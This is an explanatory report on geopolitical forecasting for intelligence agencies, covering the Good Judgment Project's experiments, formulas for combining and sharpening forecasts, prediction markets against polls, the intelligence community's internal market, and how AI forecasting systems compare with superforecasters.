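The Good Judgment Project ran randomised experiments on its own forecasters, so it could find out which of its methods worked, which winning alone would not have shown. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) report the results for the first two years, covering 199 questions, in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*. The forecasters all had at least a bachelor's degree and had completed about two hours of psychological and political tests. Most were American men. They earned $150 for the first year, regardless of accuracy.

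In the first year, the project randomly assigned 1,593 people to nine groups, and another 653 traded in markets. Some of the people in the nine groups had no training, and others had about 45 minutes of training in either probability or imagining different scenarios. The probability training taught people to ask how often similar events had happened before, to average whatever estimates they could find from polls, models and experts, and to watch for overconfidence. Within each of these three categories, some people worked alone, some worked alone but could see the spread of other people's forecasts, and some worked in online teams of up to 25.

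Both courses improved accuracy, and the probability course did more. Seeing other people's forecasts helped, and belonging to a team helped more. The project repeated the best methods in the second year and put its 60 top performers from the first year into five elite teams of 12. It called them superforecasters. The second-year scores below are on the tournament scale, where always saying 50% on a yes-or-no question scores 0.50:

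| When they forecast | Alone, untrained | Alone, trained in probability | Team, untrained | Team, trained in probability | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Middle two weeks | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Last week | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

For people working alone, training cut the score by 8% or 9%, a good result for 45 minutes of training. Its effect within teams was uneven, and trained teams did slightly worse in the first week. The table probably understates the benefit of training because some of the "untrained" people had taken the scenario course the year before.

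Teams made a bigger difference. Among untrained people, being in a team cut the score by 17% in the first week and 38% in the last. Team members shared articles and criticised one another's reasoning, but each gave a separate forecast, and the project combined the forecasts by formula. They were not acting as committees, so the result doesn't contradict IARPA's view that committees do worse than averages. Team members had also received extra instruction in explaining and criticising forecasts, so the experiment can't separate the effect of working in a team from the effect of that instruction.

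The superforecasters are the best-known result and the hardest to interpret. Before the second year, the project informally asked experts whether elite teams would work, and they disagreed. Some expected the top forecasters to fall back towards the average, as they would if they had mostly been lucky. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, a 2015 follow-up, reports that they instead kept up their accuracy two years in a row, on hundreds of questions. So forecasting politics is at least partly a skill, and an agency can find skilled people by scoring their forecasts.

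It is less clear whether grouping the top performers together made them better. The project did not randomly keep half of them in ordinary teams, so there is no comparison group. They also worked much harder, updating often enough to average 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. The extra effort could have come from the elite teams, the flattering title, or the kind of people they already were. Tetlock and colleagues admit that they don't know how well these people would have done without the label.

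*The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people and found that more accurate forecasters tended to be more intelligent, more open-minded and more knowledgeable about politics. In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (2019), Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues report that the best behavioural predictor of accuracy was how often people updated their forecasts. These are correlations, and frequent updating may partly reflect interest in the question, so an agency that simply ordered analysts to update every day might gain little.

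The same chapter tests whether fine distinctions between probabilities improve accuracy. American intelligence analysts use a seven-step scale that runs from "remote" to "almost certainly". When researchers rounded the project's forecasts to seven such steps, the superforecasters' average error rose by 6.1%, while everyone else's rose by less than 1%. The superforecasters' finer distinctions, such as between 12% and 17%, evidently carried information.

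Better methods did not help on every question. In September 2011 forecasters were asked whether a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would turn lethal by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the usual rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. The trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. One miss isn't strong evidence against their method. More worrying, when forecasters said 100% early in a question's forecasting period, they were right only about 70% of the time.

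### Markets against polls

The Good Judgment Project also ran the first large, long-running experiment to compare prediction markets with prediction polls. The experiment covered 261 events over two seasons and randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to one method or the other. Traders bought from and sold to one another, with no automated market maker, and some poll participants worked in teams. The project ranked traders by their earnings and poll participants by their Brier scores.

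Market prices were more accurate than the plain average of the poll forecasts in both seasons. But *Distilling the wisdom of crowds* (Atanasov, 2017) reports that team polls beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and corrected the average for underconfidence. The polls had their biggest advantage at the start of long questions, possibly because a trader who buys early ties up a limited budget for months, while someone in a poll can answer immediately without using up a budget.

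Whether a poll or a market is better depends on whether the sponsor has forecasters' track records. An agency running its first poll has none, so until enough questions resolve it must use something close to a plain average, which the market beat. After a year or two, a poll is probably the better choice. It also needs no trading partners, which is an advantage for a small group of people with security clearances.

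The experiment left out the superforecasters, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*. In the fourth year the project gave them their own market. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, write that this market and the project's poll formula did not differ significantly in accuracy. Good forecasters seem to do well with either method, so finding them may matter more than choosing between markets and polls.

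An agency can also use markets and polls together. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, found that combining people's stated beliefs with market prices gave more accurate forecasts than the prices alone. The prices evidently did not reflect everything traders knew, which supports Manski's advice to ask people directly.

### Sharpening the average

The formula for combining forecasts improved accuracy more than any of the psychological methods. Tetlock and colleagues credit it with a 35% improvement over a plain average, compared with about 10% for training and about 10% for teams and markets.

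Suppose three people have forecast whether a government will fall. One with an excellent record said 80% yesterday. Another with an ordinary record said 60% last week. The third said 40% two months ago and has not been back. The plain average is 60%. The formula gives less weight to old forecasts and more weight to people with good records. If the weights come out at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the weighted average is

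0.5 × 80% + 0.3 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 66%

The project averaged the logarithms of the odds (the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't). That gives 68% here.

The last step pushes the average away from 50%, which statisticians call extremizing:

sharpened forecast = p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

Here *p* is the average and *a* is a number that researchers estimate from questions whose answers they already know. If *a* is 1, the average does not change. If *a* is above 1, the average moves towards 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer, and if *a* is below 1, it moves towards 50%. Suppose five forecasters all say 70%, and *a* is 2. The result is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or 84.5%. The government case study gives an example in which 70% becomes 90%, which would require an *a* of about 2.6.

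A combined forecast of 84.5% can be right even when nobody said more than 70%, if the forecasters know different things. Suppose five forecasters each started at 50% and then learned one fact that the others don't know, such as a report of troop movements or news that ministers were moving their money abroad. Each fact alone raises the odds from even to 7 to 3. Independent evidence multiplies the odds, so two such facts give odds of (7/3)², or about 5.4 to 1, which is 84.5%. All five give (7/3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, which is 98.6%. In this example, *a* is the number of independent pieces of evidence in the group, so setting it to 2 means assuming that the five people have two pieces between them.

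If all five have read the same report and know nothing else, they have one piece of evidence and the right forecast is 70%. Sharpening counts the report twice, which raises the expected Brier score on the simple scale from 0.21 to 0.23 and could change a decision. The same applies to ten analysts citing one intercepted phone call, and to ten runs of one AI forecaster that all find the same articles. Adding more such analysts or runs does not justify a larger *a*.

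Sharpening also helps even when people share their evidence, because careless errors near the ends of the scale pull an average towards the middle. Someone who should say 95% can err upwards by only five points but downwards by much more. Moving the average slightly outwards corrects for this bias.

How much to sharpen a combined forecast depends on the crowd, so an agency can't copy the amount from someone else's tournament. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler say that sharpening formulas generally do little for superforecasters, perhaps because people in elite teams have already shared their evidence.

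The formula causes a more serious problem with rare events, because it pushes forecasts away from 50%. Suppose attacks on embassies in some region happen in 10% of comparable periods, and two analysts with different evidence each raise their estimate to 20%. Properly combined, their evidence takes the odds from 1 to 9 up to about 1 to 1.8, a probability of 36%. But because 20% is below 50%, the formula with *a* = 2 lowers it to 6%. If the ministry closes the embassy above 10%, as in the earlier example, it would keep the embassy open despite two independent warnings. Sharpening away from the usual rate for that kind of event would fix this, but it requires knowing the usual rate. A good average score over hundreds of questions could easily hide this error.

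Tetlock and colleagues report that the project's best formulas were on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. This is one of the project's best-known figures, but it is less impressive than it sounds. It includes forecasts from a question's last days, when the answer is often obvious, and a formula that gave every rare disaster a 5% chance would almost always be on the right side.

### Adding statistical models

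IARPA (2017) announced its next tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, to test whether people and machines together could forecast better than people alone. The machines were much simpler than today's AI forecasters. Most projected a series of past numbers, such as monthly oil production, into the future. USC Viterbi's *It's Not Magic, It's Science* (2020) gives two of the competition's questions: how much crude oil Venezuela would produce in October 2019, and whether any G7 country would attack Syria before December 2018. Past figures help a lot with the oil question but very little with the Syria question.

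One of the two finalists was the Information Sciences Institute at the University of Southern California, with a system called SAGE. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes its main trial, in which 1,085 people forecast 398 questions over eight months. Unlike the ACE volunteers, they came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid piecework, and earned $20 for each week in which they made at least five forecasts.

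The government's evaluators ran a control group of 538 people, who saw neither charts nor machine forecasts. SAGE's researchers randomly divided the other 547 people into three groups. The first saw news articles and charts of past data, the second also saw a model's forecast, and the third could also choose between models and adjust them. Charts and model forecasts were available for only 177 of the questions.

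A later version of the paper, *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024), gives the best official SAGE method a score of 0.3065 on the tournament scale, against 0.3398 for the best control method. This is an improvement of about 10%, which IARPA's *Hybrid Forecasting Competition* also gives for the programme.

Little of the 10% gain came from machines. Applying SAGE's formula for combining human forecasts to the control group's own forecasts produced 31% of the gain. Adding the forecasts of SAGE's participants raised this to 97%, and adding the machine forecasts supplied the rest. SAGE's best method therefore drew on about twice as many people as the control, which makes the official comparison rather unfair. But some of SAGE's participants had seen a model's forecast before answering, so the 97% probably includes part of the machines' contribution. On the questions where the strongest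 model was available, groups who had seen model forecasts were 6% more accurate in aggregate than groups who had not. Mixing in the model's own forecast improved accuracy by another 2% to 3%. None of these effects was statistically significant on its own.

The typical participant who saw the model did no better than the typical member of the control group. Only the more skilled forecasters did better than their counterparts in the control group. Benjamin and colleagues think that people need some expertise to know when to trust a model. Few participants used the adjustable models.

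The models were good enough to be worth including, though. On 153 questions where all the models had forecasts, the best one, an average of two standard statistical methods, beat the plain average of the human forecasts and was slightly behind the best formula for combining those forecasts. It also did better than a neural network. The best reason to combine it with the human forecasts is that it tended to do badly on different questions from the people, so each can correct some of the other's mistakes.

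Machine forecasts were most useful when few people had answered. On questions with a data series, SAGE's best method gave a model's forecast the same weight as those of eight average people. The model therefore had 9% of the weight if 80 average people had answered, but two thirds if only four had. The researchers deleted participants at random to simulate the same crowd covering more questions, and the forecasts got worse more slowly when they included the model. An agency with a few dozen cleared forecasters and hundreds of questions would be much like this smaller crowd. Dropping the worst forecasters as questions closed and limiting the number of people on popular questions also helped. In a simulation, these changes improved the score from 0.397 to 0.375 while using only 38% of the forecasts.

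Most of the worst machine forecasts came from bad data. Some sources, including the OECD and OPEC, revise their past figures, and some questions needed data that did not suit the models. The researchers had tried to cover as many questions as possible, and concluded that they should have covered fewer and checked the data more carefully. By the end they had a filter that could identify very bad forecasts with some success, but it was only slightly better than guessing at predicting which questions a model would forecast better than the crowd.

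The competition's rules probably limited how well the models performed. Teams could not choose or tune a model by hand for a particular question, and they sometimes had only a couple of hours' notice of a new data source. A model that specialists had built and tested for one subject, such as oil production or disease outbreaks, might have added more.

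## Did the crowds beat intelligence analysts, and why did agencies not come to rely on them?

The evidence supports a narrower claim than the most famous result of IARPA's forecasting tournament suggests. On 1 November 2013 the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius wrote that the tournament's best forecasters had performed "about 30 percent better" than the average intelligence analyst with access to intercepts and other secrets. That result suggests that amateurs who rely on newspapers can beat professionals who have secret intelligence.

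### Where the 30% figure comes from

Ignatius attributed the figure to a participant in the project, and it is unclear what data it was based on. The obvious candidate is a comparison by Seth Goldstein, a programme manager at IARPA, but Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler point out that fewer than a fifth of Goldstein's questions had closed when the column appeared. Ignatius may have seen results from the year before.

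Goldstein compared the Good Judgment Project with the Intelligence Community Prediction Market (ICPM), an internal market on a classified network where staff with security clearances traded points instead of money. Both crowds answered the same 139 questions between autumn 2013 and early summer 2014. The project's average Brier score, a measure of forecast error, was 0.15, which was 34.7% lower than the market's 0.23.

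The two crowds differed in method as well as in access to secrets. The ICPM's forecast was a market price, while the project used a formula to combine polls of both ordinary forecasters and superforecasters. In the project's own experiments, a good formula also made polls more accurate than markets, so some of the 34.7% difference is probably due to the formula, though its share can't be calculated from Goldstein's figures.

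A fairer test would have put the analysts' own probabilities through the same formula, or compared the ICPM with a market of superforecasters. The project had no superforecaster market until the following year, when that market did about as well as the formula. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler combine the two results and conclude that this is as close as anyone can come to comparing superforecasters with the ICPM on equal terms. Their reasoning is sensible, but the results come from different years and questions, and they both work for the company that sells superforecasters' predictions. They concede that nobody has data on whether any individual superforecaster beat any individual analyst.

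The ICPM's price also didn't represent the opinion of the government's specialists, because traders chose their own questions. An expert on Yemen could trade on an Italian election. The tournament's questions also had to be answerable from public news, and secret information probably helps least on such questions. Goldstein's result gives an agency a good reason to poll outsiders, who cost little and did better than a market of cleared staff. It doesn't show that secret information is useless or that specialists are worse than amateurs.

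### The ICPM against written reports

The ICPM did better against the agencies' own reports. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) examined 41 reports published between October 2012 and May 2014, each giving the agreed view of expert analysts from several agencies. The reports expressed likelihood in words, so the researchers had to convert these into numbers.

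The researchers turned each of 99 forecasts from the reports into a question and posted it on the ICPM. In an invented example, a report warns that a country will be "more at risk of widespread internal violence" and that one armed group may confront another's militia. The matching question asks whether fighting between the two groups will kill at least 100 people in a single week before 1 January 2014. The researchers made 71 questions this precise and kept the reports' loose wording in the other 28.

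Five experienced analysts who did not trade on the ICPM then read the reports. For each question, a reader first gave her own probability. She then read the report, estimated the probability it implied, updated that estimate for news since publication, and gave a new probability of her own. Because the readers were busy, most questions had two or three readers and 16 had only one.

On average, the market price was 30 percentage points away from the outcome, while the probability implied by the report was 42 points away. The market had fresher information, because the questions went up between 13 and 237 days after the reports came out. That doesn't seem to explain its lead, which should then have grown with the delay but instead shrank from 17 points when the delay was 35 days or less to under 2 points when it was more than 50. Readers who allowed for later news were still 39 points off.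 Turning the reports' broad warnings into narrow questions might also have put the reports at a disadvantage, but the market's lead was slightly wider on the 28 loosely worded questions.

The readers often disagreed about what a report meant. On 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader, their estimates of the probability the report implied differed by at least 50 percentage points. Two officials could read such a report and disagree about whether the agencies thought a war was unlikely or probable.

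David Mandel, a psychologist at Canada's defence research agency, did not accept that the market had beaten the reports. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, argued that nobody can give a personal forecast and then put it out of mind a few minutes later while reading someone else's. Readers' estimates of what the reports implied had a correlation of 0.52 with their own prior forecasts. On this view, the study had really compared the market with five analysts working outside it. Mandel then scored the readers' personal forecasts, which the original paper had not compared with the market. These are his averages on the simple Brier scale:

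| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| ICPM price | 0.188 |
| Reader's own forecast, before reading the report | 0.194 |
| What the reader thought the report implied | 0.252 |
| The same, allowing for later news | 0.238 |
| Reader's own forecast, after reading the report | 0.150 |

Analysts working alone did as well as the crowd. After reading the reports, they did slightly better than the crowd, but the difference was not statistically significant.

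Lehner and Stastny (2019), in *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, replied that the correlation proves little. Someone who guesses Toronto's average temperature for each month and then copies out a website's forecast will produce two sets of numbers that match closely, because both are high in July and low in January. A better test is whether a reader's account of a report resembles her own opinion more than it resembles other readers' opinions. Readers' accounts had an average correlation of 0.43 with their own opinions and 0.26 with other readers' opinions, which implies that personal opinion explains roughly 12% of the variation in their estimates. Lehner and Stastny also argued that a phrase such as "fair chance" has no single correct probability. Their study measured how readers interpreted the reports, as officials must also do.

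The reply seems right about the bias, although an estimate from five readers is rough, but it does not answer Mandel's strongest finding, that the readers' own forecasts were as accurate as the market's. The study is good evidence that agencies lose accuracy when they put forecasts into vague prose, but weak evidence that a market beats an experienced analyst who states a number.

The market's accuracy was also poor in absolute terms. Only 18 of the 99 events happened, so a forecaster who said 0% every time would have scored about 0.18, slightly better than the market. This comparison is approximate because Mandel's averages count a question once for each reader. Of the 15 events that the market put at around 70%, four happened. But a forecaster who always said 0% would never give a warning, while the market did separate likely events from unlikely ones. All six events that it rated above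 80% happened, and only one of the 33 that it rated below 20% did. An agency that knew this record could have corrected the forecasts in the middle of the scale and had a useful source of warnings.

### How accurate are ordinary intelligence forecasts?

Some Canadian intelligence analysts write numerical probabilities in their reports, which makes the reports much easier to score. Mandel and Barnes scored them in 2014, and Stastny and Lehner give the result as a calibration index, the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. The index was 0.016 for the Canadian reports, 0.047 for the ICPM and 0.097 for the American reports. Their square roots give typical gaps of about 13, 22 and 31 percentage points.

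The Canadian results show that professional analysts can give well-calibrated numbers without a crowd. They don't show that Canadian analysts are better than American ones, because the two groups answered different questions. Stastny and Lehner thought the American questions were unusually hard, and the Canadians, too, were better calibrated on easier questions. The Canadians tended to be underconfident, especially on the forecasts that mattered most for policy, which Mandel thinks may be because analysts are more accountable for those. Underconfidence is one of the easier faults to adjust for once a reader knows the analysts' record.

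*Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* reviews the Canadian scoring, which went on for about a decade. American agencies have nothing similar. In *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that the agencies' critics may be generalising from a handful of famous failures, but that nobody can tell because the agencies do not systematically check their estimates. The agencies never established how accurate their ordinary work was, which limits any comparison of crowds with analysts and left no baseline for judging a new method.

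### What became of the ICPM and its successors

IARPA and the Director of National Intelligence's office for analytic standards launched the ICPM in 2010. It resembled the closed market that Looney had proposed after PAM was cancelled. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that the ICPM collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people. Stastny and Lehner say only several hundred took part often.

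That is a small crowd for a market with many open questions. Even with an automated market maker, the price on an obscure question may reflect the trades of only two or three people. Perry World House (2022), a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, recommended that the next government platform ask people for their forecasts and combine them instead of running a market.

The ICPM closed because no agency took it on permanently, not because trading was thin. IARPA develops new methods and then looks for another agency to run them. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint assessments, took over the market but later handed it back. IARPA's leaders decided that running a finished system was not their job, and the funding expired in 2020. One official interviewed by Samotin and colleagues estimated that 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports cited the market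 over its lifetime. None of the interviewees knew of any attempt to use the tournament's polls in a finished report, although the agencies circulated the Good Judgment Project's training course.

Later American efforts were open to the public. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology ran a forecasting site called Foretell, which became INFER at a University of Maryland research laboratory. RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the American government, rebranded the site in February 2024 and launched it as the RAND Forecasting Initiative that September (RAND, 2024). Its goal was to become the world's leading crowdsourced forecasting enterprise on American policy questions, and RAND stated a similar goal in May 2025 (RAND, 2025).

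The initiative has since closed, and its website is now a read-only archive. RAND gives no date or reason for the closure in its notice there. The site and its predecessors collected 200,901 forecasts from 3,433 people on 409 questions, or about 490 per question, so a shortage of forecasters is unlikely to be why it closed.

Many officials had liked the idea of a public platform. Of the 18 interviewees who gave Samotin and colleagues an opinion, nine wanted only an unclassified platform, six wanted both an unclassified and a classified one, and three wanted only a classified one. An unclassified platform attracts more people and lets allies join, which every interviewee supported. The objections were that it might reveal the agencies' concerns and that hostile governments could try to manipulate it.

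Britain chose a forecasting platform for insiders, called Cosmic Bazaar. According to Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar*, civil servants, diplomats, intelligence staff and academics forecast anonymously on its website and debate the answers. Anonymity lets a junior official contradict a senior one. Samotin and colleagues suggested in 2022 that American agencies should study the site to learn how a platform's design affects use. High participation would not show that officials rely on the forecasts, because the ICPM had plenty of willing forecasters but few officials who read the results.

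### Why officials made so little use of the forecasts

Between June 2021 and May 2022, Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 people whose jobs had ranged from regional analyst to National Security Advisor. They sorted the answers into five explanations, and interviewees could give more than one. Sixty percent blamed bureaucratic politics, meaning that analysts had no professional reason to use the forecasts or that no office was responsible for them. Another 56% blamed a lack of interest among decision makers, and 48% said that too few people knew how accurate the forecasts were. Only two people mentioned difficulty of use, and two mentioned opaque methods.

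These percentages are a rough guide. The main question was how to get new forecasting projects past the research stage, which encourages answers about sponsors and budgets. The researchers also found most of their interviewees through earlier forecasting projects, so they probably heard from few people who thought the idea was bad.

Some analysts disliked being scored. One interviewee thought that mid-level officials would be apprehensive about a system that recorded their mistakes. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, say that many in the intelligence agencies resist scientific measurement and prefer to judge analysis by critical review. But 4,300 people volunteered for a market that scored them, and one interviewee said that many did so because it was fun. Analysts seem to have been happy to be scored in a game but to have resisted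 the scoring of official reports, where a bad record could damage a career or an agency's standing.

Analysts also often did not know how accurate the ICPM was. One had assumed its users were bored people "who did not have an actual job". This lack of knowledge would have been easy to fix if it were the main problem. But another interviewee doubted that statistics would help much, and thought a few stories of a forecast changing a senior official's decision would persuade more analysts than any rigorous study.

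Such stories were hard to find, partly because of the questions. *Collaborative Intelligence*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, criticizes IARPA for choosing tournament questions that were easy to write and resolve at the expense of their relevance to policy. One interviewee thought the designers had tried to make analysis "more accurate rather than more useful". The invented report on internal violence shows why an accurate forecast may not be useful. An official wants to know whether a country is falling apart, but the question a market can settle is whether 100 people will die in one week.

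Another interviewee argued that most important decisions don't depend on whether a chance is 20% or 40%. The difference wouldn't matter to an official who would act at 10%, but it would to one who would act at 30%. Officials seldom work out these thresholds, so they can't tell which forecasts should change their minds, and an accurate forecast seems irrelevant. Question writers could ask officials beforehand what probability would change their decision.

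The interviewees' favourite remedy was a senior "champion" who would demand the forecasts. One said that if a few appeared in the President's Daily Brief, other offices would want theirs there too. Samotin and colleagues agree that interest from senior officials matters most, because it would give analysts a reason to cite the forecasts. This fits the history, as PAM also had no agency that wanted its results and the ICPM could not keep a host.

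But it doesn't explain why no senior official asked for the ICPM's forecasts in ten years. The most likely reason is that the forecasts rarely concerned decisions officials were about to make. The memo from the Federation of American Scientists therefore suggests having staff from bodies such as the National Security Council help write the questions. Samotin and colleagues expect AI tools to meet many of the same obstacles. But this obstacle should be easier for an AI forecaster to overcome, because it doesn't need weeks to gather a crowd and could answer a question an official thought of that morning.

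The lack of reasons probably mattered more than the figure of two people out of 25 suggests. Officials also struggled to interpret a probability without the logic behind it, which neither the ICPM nor the tournament compiled, but the researchers counted this complaint under "lack of interest". When asked what should accompany a crowd's forecast, most interviewees wanted to know how the platform worked, and others wanted the evidence or the forecasters' expertise. In Stastny and Lehner's study, readers sometimes benefited from a report even when they rejected its conclusion. In 37 cases a reader moved her own forecast in the opposite direction from the one the report implied, and in 32 of them she became more accurate, apparently because she had learned something from the report's analysis, which a price alone doesn't include.

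But collecting reasons is not enough. The initiative closed even though RAND's archive lists 183,752 written rationales, about nine for every ten forecasts. Officials don't have time to read hundreds of comments on one question, so someone has to condense them into a short argument.

Agencies could require analysts to use the forecasts. In Samotin and colleagues' interviews, 60% favoured making analysts mention a crowd's forecast and explain any disagreement with it. Opponents expected analysts to cite the number as a formality and otherwise ignore it. Requiring analysts to explain disagreement seems more useful than requiring only a citation, because it makes them think about why the crowd might be right and shows senior readers where opinions differ. It would work only if the crowd had answered a question close to the analyst's own.

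*Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, RAND, May 2026) proposes a gentler approach. It would build forecasting into structured techniques that analysts already use, such as scenario planning and red teaming, in which a group argues from an adversary's point of view. For example, analysts might sketch three ways a civil war could develop, pick an early sign of each, and ask forecasters how likely each sign is to appear by the summer. Readers would get the reasons that a probability alone lacks, and could see from the forecasts which scenario to take most seriously.

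This should make forecasts less threatening, since analysts would be using the crowd instead of competing with it, and the numbers would appear in a familiar kind of report. It also gives forecasters better questions than those chosen for being easy to resolve. But the paper is for analysts and their managers, and the practice would still need a senior official who wants the numbers in order to last.

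## How accurate are AI forecasters on security questions?

On public questions that resolve within a few months, the best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters. But the main tests mix questions about war with ones about share prices, sport and the weather, and the tests devoted to war provide much weaker evidence.

Governments have used computers to forecast unrest before. From 2007, DARPA's Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS) ran statistical models on news reports and other data to predict rebellions and international crises. In the 2010s, an IARPA-funded system called EMBERS did something similar for protests in Latin America. Both could forecast only the kinds of event their builders had chosen in advance, whereas an AI forecaster accepts almost any question written in ordinary language.

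### How an AI forecaster works

Suppose an official asks whether country A's army will enter country B before 1 March. The system first has to turn this into things it can look up. The company Cassi AI has a language model write sub-questions and search queries, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026). Here the sub-questions might be how often similar build-ups have ended in invasion, whether A has called up reservists, and whether the two governments are still talking. The system then searches for news on each and throws out articles that are old or irrelevant. (A false article planted by A could get in at this point.)

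*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the hedge fund Bridgewater, in which the model chooses each search based on what earlier searches found. The paper reports that search quality strongly affects forecast quality.

Several copies of the model, known as agents, do this research separately, because a single run may miss an important report or start from the wrong historical rate. Each agent returns a probability with its reasoning. If five agents return 12%, 14%, 14%, 15% and 45%, the plain average is 20%.

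Alur and colleagues found that showing all the answers to another copy of the model and asking it for a final figure produced worse forecasts than the plain average, because the model gave too much weight to outliers such as the 45%. They got better results with a supervisor agent that looks for points on which the others disagree and runs more searches to settle them. If the 45% came from a report that A had called up its reservists, the supervisor might find that A does this every February for an exercise and return 14%, or that this year's call-up is far larger than usual and return a much higher figure.

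The last step is a statistical adjustment. Language models hedge: Alur and colleagues found that they often give about 60% to an event that deserves 85%, probably because of how companies train them on human ratings. The system corrects this with a formula called Platt scaling:

new log-odds = *a* × old log-odds + *c*

The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. If *c* is zero, this is the sharpening formula from the ACE tournament, with the same weakness on rare dangers. With *a* = 1.5 and *c* = 0, the supervisor's 14% falls to 6%. But if such build-ups end in invasion 5% of the time, and the researchers keep *a* at 1.5 and set *c* so that a forecast of 5% stays at 5%, the same 14% rises to 22%. A ministry that closes its embassy above 10% would keep it open after the first adjustment and close it after the second. Values of *a* and *c* fitted to thousands of mixed questions are unlikely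 to suit invasions, so an agency should ask to see the forecast both before and after the adjustment.

These methods matter, but the underlying model matters more. Metaculus is a public forecasting platform that runs contests for AI forecasters, or "bots". In *FutureEval*, it estimates that good software around a model improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in models. The winners of its contests used an average of 1.7 research sources, compared with 1.0 for the other entrants.

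### Results against human forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which gives each entrant 500 questions a round. Half are "market questions" taken from public forecasting platforms, and half are "dataset questions" that a program generates from data series on subjects such as armed conflict, interest rates and share prices. Nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are due, so a model can't have learned them in training, as the research group Epoch AI points out.

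In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that Cassi's system was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, with a one-sided p-value of 0.41. If the two were equally accurate, a gap like the one observed would arise by chance about 41% of the time. The p-values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16, so the case for parity is weaker for them. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The Institute thought its results fit parity better than an AI lead because the margins of error overlapped so much.

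The human scores in this comparison date from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered one set of questions. The Institute compares these scores with those of later AI systems by adjusting each score for the difficulty of the questions. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but had apparently published no results from it by early December.

FutureEval, the Metaculus contest, avoids this problem by having people and bots answer the same new questions each season. In spring 2026, according to Metaculus, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, and ten professionals with excellent records on the platform answered 99 of them. Metaculus picked the ten best bots using only the questions that the professionals had not answered, so that lucky forecasts on the shared questions couldn't get a bot selected. It then compared the two teams' median forecasts. The professionals had three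 days for each question and could discuss it, while the bots had the last hour and a half and could not see the professionals' forecasts.

For a yes-or-no question, the score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. If the professionals gave that outcome 60% and the bots gave it 49%, the bots score about −20. The professionals' average lead has been:

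| Season | Professionals' lead (points per question) |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, published 1 December 2026) reports a lead of 0.26 points, which is like giving 60% to the right answer when the bots gave it 59.8%. The two-sided p-value was 0.935. Together, the lead and p-value imply a standard error of about three points, so the true gap could be about six points in either direction. The change from 2025 is much too big to be noise.

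Wilson also found that a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, so an agency that buys AI forecasts has to score the systems and keep the good ones, as the Good Judgment Project did with people. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

People and bots also compete directly in the Metaculus Cup, which has about fifty questions a season. One question was whether the United States would attack Iran (Alexander 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*). In spring 2026, humans took the first two places and the AI company Preseen came third. By 20 August, midway through the summer season, AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports these standings but compares them to exhibition matches, even though he works with Preseen and had reason to make more of them. His caution is fair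 for a contest of about fifty questions.

De Neufville had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He now thinks their main advantage is how much research they can do, since a model can do in half an hour what would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from documents published by Ethiopia's election board. An intelligence agency with few Amharic speakers would value that ability regardless of the system's Brier score.

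### The old baseline and the market price

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it had an interest in disputing the ForecastBench result. In *Not So Fast* (2026), it argues that the Institute compared AI systems that keep improving with human performance from two years earlier. The human forecasters had also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although superforecasters normally do better when they discuss questions and return to them.

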